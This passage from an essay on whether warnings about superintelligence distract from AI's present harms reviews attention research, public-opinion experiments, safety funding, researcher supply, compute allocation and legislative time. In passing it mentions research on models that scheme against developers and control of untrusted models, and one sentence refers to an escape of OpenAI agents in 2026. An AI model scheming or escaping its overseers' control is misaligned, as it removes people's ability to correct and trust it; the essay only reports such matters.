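For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of superintelligence caused it, and whether it would distract anyone even if both were true. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed superintelligence, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down risks. AI companies also talk about present problems. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

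Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which takes a side in the dispute. His affiliation is no reason to dismiss their analysis, but much of it shows only that nobody has proved the four effects, which may still exist.

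Their version is also mostly about companies and politicians. An argument about the public needs different premises:

1. Warnings about superintelligence make people think about it more.
2. People have a limited supply of attention, or of worry, for public problems.
3. At least some of what superintelligence gains comes from the present harms of AI, and not from unrelated subjects such as inflation or football.
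4. So people pay less attention to present harms, or worry about them less.

Testing the first premise requires comparing people who have seen the warnings with people who haven't. Testing the second requires evidence that public attention is limited. The third is the hardest to test, because it depends on what people would otherwise have been thinking about. Someone who reads about extinction instead of sports, for example, hasn't spent any less time on algorithmic bias. This is also the premise that critics most often leave out.

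### Is public attention a fixed supply?

The idea that public attention is limited comes from research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which problems people consider important. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that this process is zero-sum, so one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. More channels would not have made room for many more issues, because the audience's attention was limited too. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, people named four or five at most on average.

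Zhu turned this into an equation. For an issue with one rival, the weekly change in the share of people who consider it the country's most important problem is

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

Here *P* is the share of people who already name the issue, and *Q* is the share who name its rival. *M* is the number of stories about the issue in the previous week, *N* is the number about the rival, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly people respond to coverage. The first product represents people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the second represents people who switch the other way. Zhu multiplied coverage by concern because news about a war can only win over people who currently care more about something else.

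Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, when Americans were worried about the budget deficit, the Gulf crisis and a recession. Concern shifted between the deficit and the war as he expected. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, people went from worrying about the deficit to worrying about war, and when the federal government shut down that October, many went back. But news about the war or the deficit made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about what both would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competition, but two of the four were weak enough that they could be due to chance.

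Thirty years later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) examined Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. It found that issues on the American public's agenda mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over that period. Material welfare issues were more likely to compete, while issues tied to "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together.

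This is good evidence for the second premise, but it doesn't establish the third. Superintelligence and biased software may compete for attention, as the war and the deficit did, or they may be parts of one issue. A person who tells Gallup that AI is the country's biggest problem could have either in mind, or both. If reporters who cover extinction warnings also mention job losses and fraud, the warnings could increase concern about present harms, as war news increased concern about the recession. AI as a whole would then take attention from some other issue.

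### Worry and attention are different

Psychologists have a similar theory about emotion. According to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, Elke Weber coined "finite pool of worry" in 2006 for the idea that people can cope with only so many bad things at a time. On this theory, when concern about one threat rises, concern about another should fall.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces old ones, because it frightened almost everyone at once and was unrelated to the threats they already feared. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's reported worries and attention in the United States, Italy and China, along with Twitter posts and news coverage. As COVID took up more attention, climate change received less. But people did not worry less about climate change, and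 those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. Weber co-authored the study, which found evidence against her own theory. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021) similarly reports that 1,858 people in Britain, surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020, showed little sign of caring less about the climate.

Some evidence points the other way. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, which found that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger when COVID cases and deaths rose. But tweets are a poor guide to private worry, since people might have had less time or inclination to post angrily about the climate during a lockdown.

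A bigger complication is that attention may affect worry over time. University of Colorado psychologist Leaf Van Boven explains in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) that drawing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, can make it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. A risk that people ignore seems less serious. If extinction stories pushed biased software out of the news for years, concern about biased software might fade, even if nobody became less worried about it on the day they read about extinction. Concern about climate change survived a year of neglect, but people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and fewer have ever heard of biased credit scores.

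### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment.

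They randomly divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about present harms and the third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

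Participants then rated several statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. Capability was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". Likelihood was their estimate of the chance that each outcome would occur within ten years, and impact was how significant they thought it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability, the second likelihood and impact, and the third all three.

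The distraction argument predicts that people who read about extinction will give present harms lower ratings. These are the effects of the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
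| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *p* means that chance alone would seldom produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many will produce some small *p* values by luck, so they adjusted the values to account for this.

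Of the seven results about present harms, six are positive, although only one of them is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It deserves to be taken seriously, because someone who thinks that humanity might die out could well decide that a biased algorithm matters less. But the June experiment, which had more people, found a slight rise, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with that result. The extinction headlines may have made present harms seem a little less important, but they did not do so consistently, and the effect can't have been large.

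The participants were also more worried about the present to begin with. In June, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be surprising if they took "existential" literally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

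Such an experiment could miss other kinds of distraction. Its participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already made everyone less concerned about present harms, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

The researchers also chose what participants read, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction might replace one about biased software. And ratings don't force anyone to choose between the two dangers, since a person can give both nine out of ten. The participants did rate the benefits of AI, but someone can say that AI will probably improve medicine without taking an interest in a local hospital's plan to use it.

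### Attention since the warnings of 2023

In late 2023, Grunewald used Google searches to study what happened after the warnings spread, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on the result. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring's open letters than between the launch of ChatGPT and the letters. Grunewald then estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches for existential risk, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk were one standard deviation higher, searches for copyright were 0.3 lower, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were 0.3 higher. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero.

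That is weak evidence, as Grunewald admitted. Interest in all things AI was growing in 2023, so searches for algorithmic bias could have risen and still been lower than they would have been without the warnings. Copyright also covers much besides AI. Still, the harm the critics predicted should have been easiest to see at that time, and it was hard to find.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in later Google searches, up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, and barely changed even during the British government's AI safety summit that November. In August 2025 newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, as did searches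 for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time. After more than two years of extinction warnings, the public still noticed a present harm, and this seems to have drawn some people's attention to the risk of extinction as well.

Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which they tested, and distracting the groups that try to influence policy, and he doubts that either has happened.

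People disagree about whether talk of superintelligence distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". The same overview accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction of individuals, but it treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. The effect on newsrooms is also an open question, because search data show what readers look for rather than what editors print. Testing it would require counting stories about present harms in the same newspapers over several years and checking whether there were fewer in weeks when extinction was in the news.

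### What warnings do to people's view of AI

Even if talk of superintelligence doesn't make people forget AI's harms, it might put them off its benefits. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In the first half of 2026, they questioned 97 Americans before and after giving them a packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

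Answers to the question "Do you think AI has a positive or negative impact on society?" became clearly more negative. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for this question and 37 for people's loss of confidence that testing could make AI safe. But on whether AI would replace human workers, the data fitted no change about seven times better than a change. Reading about catastrophe did not change people's expectations about jobs, which is more evidence against distraction.

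The change in overall opinion matters more for anyone who wants people to use AI in clinics and schools, because a person who thinks AI is bad for society may be slower to accept a useful tool. But the experiment doesn't show that this happens. Participants' answers about whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor varied too much to show a change in either direction. The articles covered both social harms and extinction, so we can't tell which topic lowered people's opinion of AI. Participants who had just read three alarming articles may also have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

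Most of the experiment tested the effect of wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products. In some versions the software "thinks" and "makes decisions", while in others it "exhibits patterns". The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. Hou and colleagues infer that people may respond more to a text's substance than to its style, though they add that years of exposure could have effects that one session can't reveal. The experiment tested human-like descriptions of software, but if the result also holds for "God-like AI", replacing that term with a plainer one would make the debate clearer without changing many minds.

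Few people seem to think of AI as a god. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable answers. The most common comparisons were with tools and brains, at about 10% each, and search engines, at 9%. Gods accounted for about 1%, or 141 answers. Adding genies, wizards and characters from folklore brings the total to 6%.

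Comparisons of AI to a god became more common over the period, and the people who made them trusted AI more than others did and were more willing to use it. One wrote that AI is like a god "because It knows everything", which is very different from Musk's demon. The danger of the godlike image may be that people believe whatever a chatbot tells them. But this kind of survey can't show whether the image causes the trust or the reverse. The question was also about how AI works, so people had little reason to mention what it might become.

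### What makes people act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. This method prevents people from rating every message as important.

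Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. People were more likely to reject than to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. Most groups ranked it last or second to last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The result is more believable because the researchers belong to the AI safety community and take extinction seriously, yet concluded that it is a poor subject for a public campaign. They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that none of these explanations comes from an experiment on AI.

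The survey also has limits. It ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any message would move. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so the wording of one can greatly affect the theme's score. A line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real pulled down the overall score for mental health. Nobody had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

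The survey also predates the escape of the OpenAI agents in 2026. If warnings fail partly because nothing like what they describe has ever happened, that incident could make them more persuasive, so the survey would be worth repeating.

### Why people can worry and still not act

Warnings about extinction raised concern in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi but came last in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. The studies measured different things, and both results could be true of the same person. Suppose a woman rates the danger of job losses at eight out of ten and the danger of extinction at five. After reading alarming headlines, she raises extinction to six. Her concern about jobs hasn't changed, so the headlines have not distracted her. If a campaigner then asks which message is more compelling, she will still choose the one about jobs.

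There is the same gap between worry and priority for AI as a whole. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Concerns about present harms and about superintelligence were both common, but neither was near the top of the public's list, which suggests that they compete for attention more with other issues than with each other.

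People who act on warnings of extinction from AI are unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. High attendance at such events is therefore weak evidence that the warnings are reaching new people.

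So the distraction argument is wrong about what individuals worry about, at least in the short run. It may still be right about newsrooms or the slow effects of neglect, which these studies were not designed to detect. Extinction warnings are more likely to do harm by making people gloomier about AI in general, including the uses that could help them.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start from what people already care about. Anger about a teenager's death could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and clear liability for developers, and the same rules would be useful against more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental cause. But they admit that a campaign about present harms might stop at shallow measures. A law that only set an age limit for chatbots would protect some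 teenagers but wouldn't require anyone to test a more capable model before release.

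## Do the two aims compete for money, researchers and computing power?

The two aims are more likely to compete for resources than for concern. People can care about both at once, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other, and a researcher or a chip can do only one job at a time. Competition depends on whether the total supply of resources can grow and whether the same people decide how to divide it.

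### Who spends what

Superintelligence risk used to attract very little money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. The 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, because many figures are best guesses and some funders give to others on the list. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

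"AI safety" also covers more than superintelligence risk. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for an estimated $250 million of the 2026 total, and its safety programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effect on young people. But the total leaves out research that AI companies do on their own models. Governments add some more. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, said on its website in 2025 that its funding was £66 million a year.

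The largest new source of funding for work on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes MacArthur and Ford. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy.

Spending on useful applications is much harder to add up, since hospitals, companies and science agencies pay for them out of their ordinary budgets. In July 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced $100 million for research institutes that use AI in fields such as materials and mental health. That October, OpenAI said its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or protecting society from AI's dangers. But by September 2026 the foundation had announced only $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report cited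 by Manifund.

Commercial spending is far larger. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

| Spending | Period | Amount | Share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 philanthropic funders | 2025 | $0.57 billion | 0.5% |
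| AI safety, 13 philanthropic funders | 2026, expected | $1.85 billion | 1.6% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025, one year | about $0.09 billion | 0.08% |
| Humanity AI | yearly average over five years | $0.1 billion | 0.09% |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | one-year target set in 2026 | $1 billion | 0.9% |
| Nvidia's revenue | one quarter of 2026 | $115.8 billion | 100% |

At its current rate, Nvidia takes in as much revenue in about a day and a half as philanthropists give to AI safety in a year. Customers use its chips for everything from drug research to advertising, so not all of that revenue counts as spending on useful applications. Still, the comparison suggests that safety donors could be doing only limited harm to applications overall. If they all funded applications instead, their money would equal less than half of one percent of Nvidia's annual revenue. The switch could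 matter a great deal for applications without paying customers, such as tutors for poor schools or tools for diagnosing rare diseases, but it would make little difference to a company that sells software to rich hospitals.

### What a donor gives up

Suppose a foundation has decided to spend $10 million on AI this year. If it gives $6 million to research on controlling superintelligence, only $4 million is left for a diagnostic tool. Within that budget, spending on one crowds out the other dollar for dollar. But the foundation's trustees could have set a larger budget by taking money from their climate programme or their endowment, and another donor could pay for the diagnostic tool. Across the whole economy, money for superintelligence risk can come out of any other spending, including holidays and new cars.

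A few donors fund both aims from one budget. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, though most of its AI work is about beneficial uses and faster progress. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His priorities include off-switches and speed limits for AI, as well as AI for healthcare.

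Even this fund's budget was flexible. Manifund reports that its organisers expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in their main 2026 round and ended up recommending about $63 million. Part of the reason may be that Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a second donor. An applicant with an AI healthcare project was therefore not simply competing with safety researchers for a share of $28 million.

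Coefficient Giving is the most important case because it is so large. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Its total giving grew in 2025 too, by over 50% according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so that year's increase in AI funding did not come from reallocating a fixed budget.

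Coefficient's spending on global health might still have grown faster without the AI work. But the extra money would have gone to programmes such as malaria nets, because medical AI was never a large part of Coefficient's work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient for projects, worth $10–30 million in total, to help people in poorer countries benefit from AI and avoid its risks. The call expressly excludes building new AI tools for particular health problems, so a start-up developing a tuberculosis detector would not have got this money, whatever the size of the safety budget.

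Coefficient's spending on risk reduction could also pay for malaria nets if the companies it invests in do well. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its advice on AI policy free of any financial interest. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, not money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs on its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find good projects. A new donor with $100 million for safety may therefore compete less with medical AI than with other safety donors who need the same advisers.

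### The Anthropic windfall

The supply of charitable money may soon grow enormously. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the company, its staff and its founders could give much of what they own to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes three sources of this money. The company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, by up to three to one. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their personal holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

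The technology site TechCrunch valued the first two sources at about $156 billion when the shares were at $95. The total moves with the share price, and four days later it was down to about $144 billion. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price of $83, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that price, the total would be nearly $200 billion.

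Very little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which give donors tax relief at once but let them wait years before passing the money to charities. The founders' promise is also the least secure of the three, since Anthropic's share prospectus describes it as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

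No one has announced how the donors will divide the money between causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes charities from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask for some of it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might make large donations to traditional charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example of such a group is workers who lose out because of AI, which is a present harm. Anthropic's commitments so far also lean towards the near term. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places young workers in charities to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

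In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) models how much of the AI industry's new wealth might reach AI safety, given that some is tied up in shares, donors pay out only part of the rest each year, and most of that goes to other causes. As a rough illustration, if the nearly $200 billion paid out a tenth of its value each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $2 billion a year. That is more than all 13 funders expect to give in 2026, and it would leave $18 billion a year for everything else. With that much new money, both aims could grow several times over without taking funding from each other. Awkwardly, the donations will be large only if a company building frontier AI stays valuable.

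### How much would be worth spending?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out how much a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing a danger that will either strike once or pass. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar is worth as much in extra chance of survival as it would be in consumption. This gives

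*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. *η* measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. If *η* is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.

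Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01 for *η* and assumes a 1% risk of extinction. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of income.

In his full model, the best level of spending is much higher. The model assumes that half the risk cannot be removed at any price, that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest, and that the danger comes in ten years. Under those assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income every year until then, which would cut the risk of everyone dying from 1% to 0.67%. The spending figure gives no weight to people not yet born. Counting just one future generation, as large as today's, raises it to 29.5%.

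Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations using different ones. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of national income. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American national income at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 170 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

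The weakest part of Jones's calculation is the estimate of how much spending reduces extinction risk. The value he puts on a life comes from decades of research on what people will pay for safety, but he has no data on how much risk a billion dollars removes, so he tries a wide range of guesses. If his baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money were five times less effective, the optimal spending in his model would be zero. The model also ignores the time it takes to hire and train people. Coefficient struggles to find enough staff to give away $1 billion well, so a field that suddenly received $310 billion would probably waste most of it. The model is a good reason to spend much more than today, but it can't reliably show how much to spend next year.

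The model also doesn't imply that we should spend less on useful AI, because it takes money for safety from consumption in general, and medical software is a tiny part of that. How the money is raised could change this. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. A 1% tax on sales equal to Nvidia's would raise about $4.6 billion a year, two and a half times the philanthropic total for 2026. But it would make chips slightly more expensive for hospitals and schools, or for the companies that serve them. A general income tax wouldn't single out these buyers.

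### Who does the research?

A doctorate in machine learning takes about five years, so even with more money, work on both aims will have to draw largely on people who already have the skills for the next few years. These researchers choose for themselves which aim to work on, though salaries and grants influence them.

Conference papers give some idea of which topics researchers have chosen. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by topic. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Papers on AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms, rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, and Silva argues that safety now overshadows ethics.

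Safety research could have overtaken ethics without taking researchers from it. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled in five years while the total number of papers tripled, so ethics' overall share grew. In 2025 ethics made up only 4.2% of papers at the general conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear, and its share there might have been higher without the competition. But almost nine in ten papers that year were about neither safety nor ethics, so any researchers that safety drew away most likely came from that much larger group.

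Much of this safety work also has uses today. Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers are about working out what happens inside models, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A company with a customer-service chatbot needs all of these. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about the subjects closest to superintelligence risk, such as models that scheme against their developers or ways to control untrusted models.

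Silva's strongest finding is that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some of this gap exists because Silva generally counted research on social bias as ethics. But Silva also found papers showing that filters for toxic language and methods of training models to behave well can harm speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, although the harm came from safety measures. A safety researcher who never reads such work could make a model safer for some people and worse for others.

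Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors into the two groups by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the group labels at random.

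The divide is real, but the headline figure of 83.1% exaggerates it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both lists. The study's separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) fit the overall 83.1% exactly if the calculation leaves out collaborations with mixed authors. The overall figure would then exclude about half of the regular authors, although some of them may have done no more than mention fairness once in a safety paper. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people connect the two fields, with the top 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest routes between them. That figure was still 52.9% in the network with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide.

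A lack of contact between the two groups is bad for cooperation, but it also suggests that they aren't hiring away each other's staff. There is very little direct evidence about where safety researchers come from. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who moved into the field after an average of 15 years in technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. That sample is too small to represent the field, and "technology" might include medical AI.

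Recruitment efforts are better evidence of whether the two aims compete for researchers. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could found new safety organisations, and it pays for higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for them. It has also given $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These efforts would draw more people from mathematics and the frontier companies than from teams building tools for hospitals. Hospitals probably compete for engineers mainly with the frontier companies, which pay far more than a charity or health service can.

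### Who gets the chips?

Competition is easiest to see in computing power, because a company's chips are in one place and its managers decide what each one does. The company needs chips to train new models, answer users' questions and do research, including safety research. Anthropic runs its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for charities in-house, and all three ultimately depend on the same supply of computing power.

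When all of a company's chips are in use, giving more to its safety team means taking them from other work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to train its next model and 10,000 for all other research. The safety team asks for another 5,000. If these come from training, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 120, and a rival may release its model first. If they come from serving customers, some people wait longer for answers or stop paying. The company can order more chips, but they need buildings and electricity, which take months or years to arrange.

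In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to find ways within four years to control AI much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the same period. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the total grew fivefold, the share would fall to 4%.

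OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it began, following the departures of Sutskever and Leike in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20%. They said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and nobody had explained how to calculate the promised share.

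This is the best-documented case of safety research being denied a resource, but near-term benefits were not the only competing use. OpenAI could use the chips for its whole business, which includes helping children with homework and training the next frontier model. Within a company, both aims compete with the next model for computing power. A company that moves chips from its products to a big training run has fewer left for schools and clinics, whatever it does about safety.

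A promise like OpenAI's would be harder to break if the company specified a number of chip-hours for each quarter and let an outsider check the records. Another approach is to give researchers computing power that no AI company controls. Manifund notes that Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, which is less than Nvidia currently takes in each hour. It would still support many experiments, but researchers studying a company's unreleased models would also need its permission.

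## Do the two aims compete for lawmakers' time?

Donors can give more money and companies can buy more chips, but a legislature has only so much time each year. Hospitals may need laws on who pays for medical software or who can train models on patient records. Present harms and superintelligence risk also require laws. If lawmakers have time for only one AI bill, supporters of each aim have a reason to keep the other bills off the agenda.

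### Why time can be scarcer than money

In the two-year US Congress that ended in January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and passed 274 laws. Most bills died in committee. A contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, and opponents can then take another 30 hours, so one bill can occupy the Senate for most of a week. If no senator objects, the Senate can pass a bill in minutes. The House has a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes but requires a two-thirds majority. Two AI bills therefore compete for floor time mainly when people oppose them.

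In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain how this scarcity affects policy. Committees let Congress work on many subjects in parallel, so one can study drug prices while another studies AI. But big decisions go through party leaders and the full chamber, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time. A problem can get worse for years until a crisis, or a new way of seeing it, forces it onto the agenda. Lawmakers then tend to make large changes at once. Federal budgets fit this pattern. Most yearly changes in spending on a programme are tiny and a few are enormous, while moderate changes are rarer than in a bell curve.

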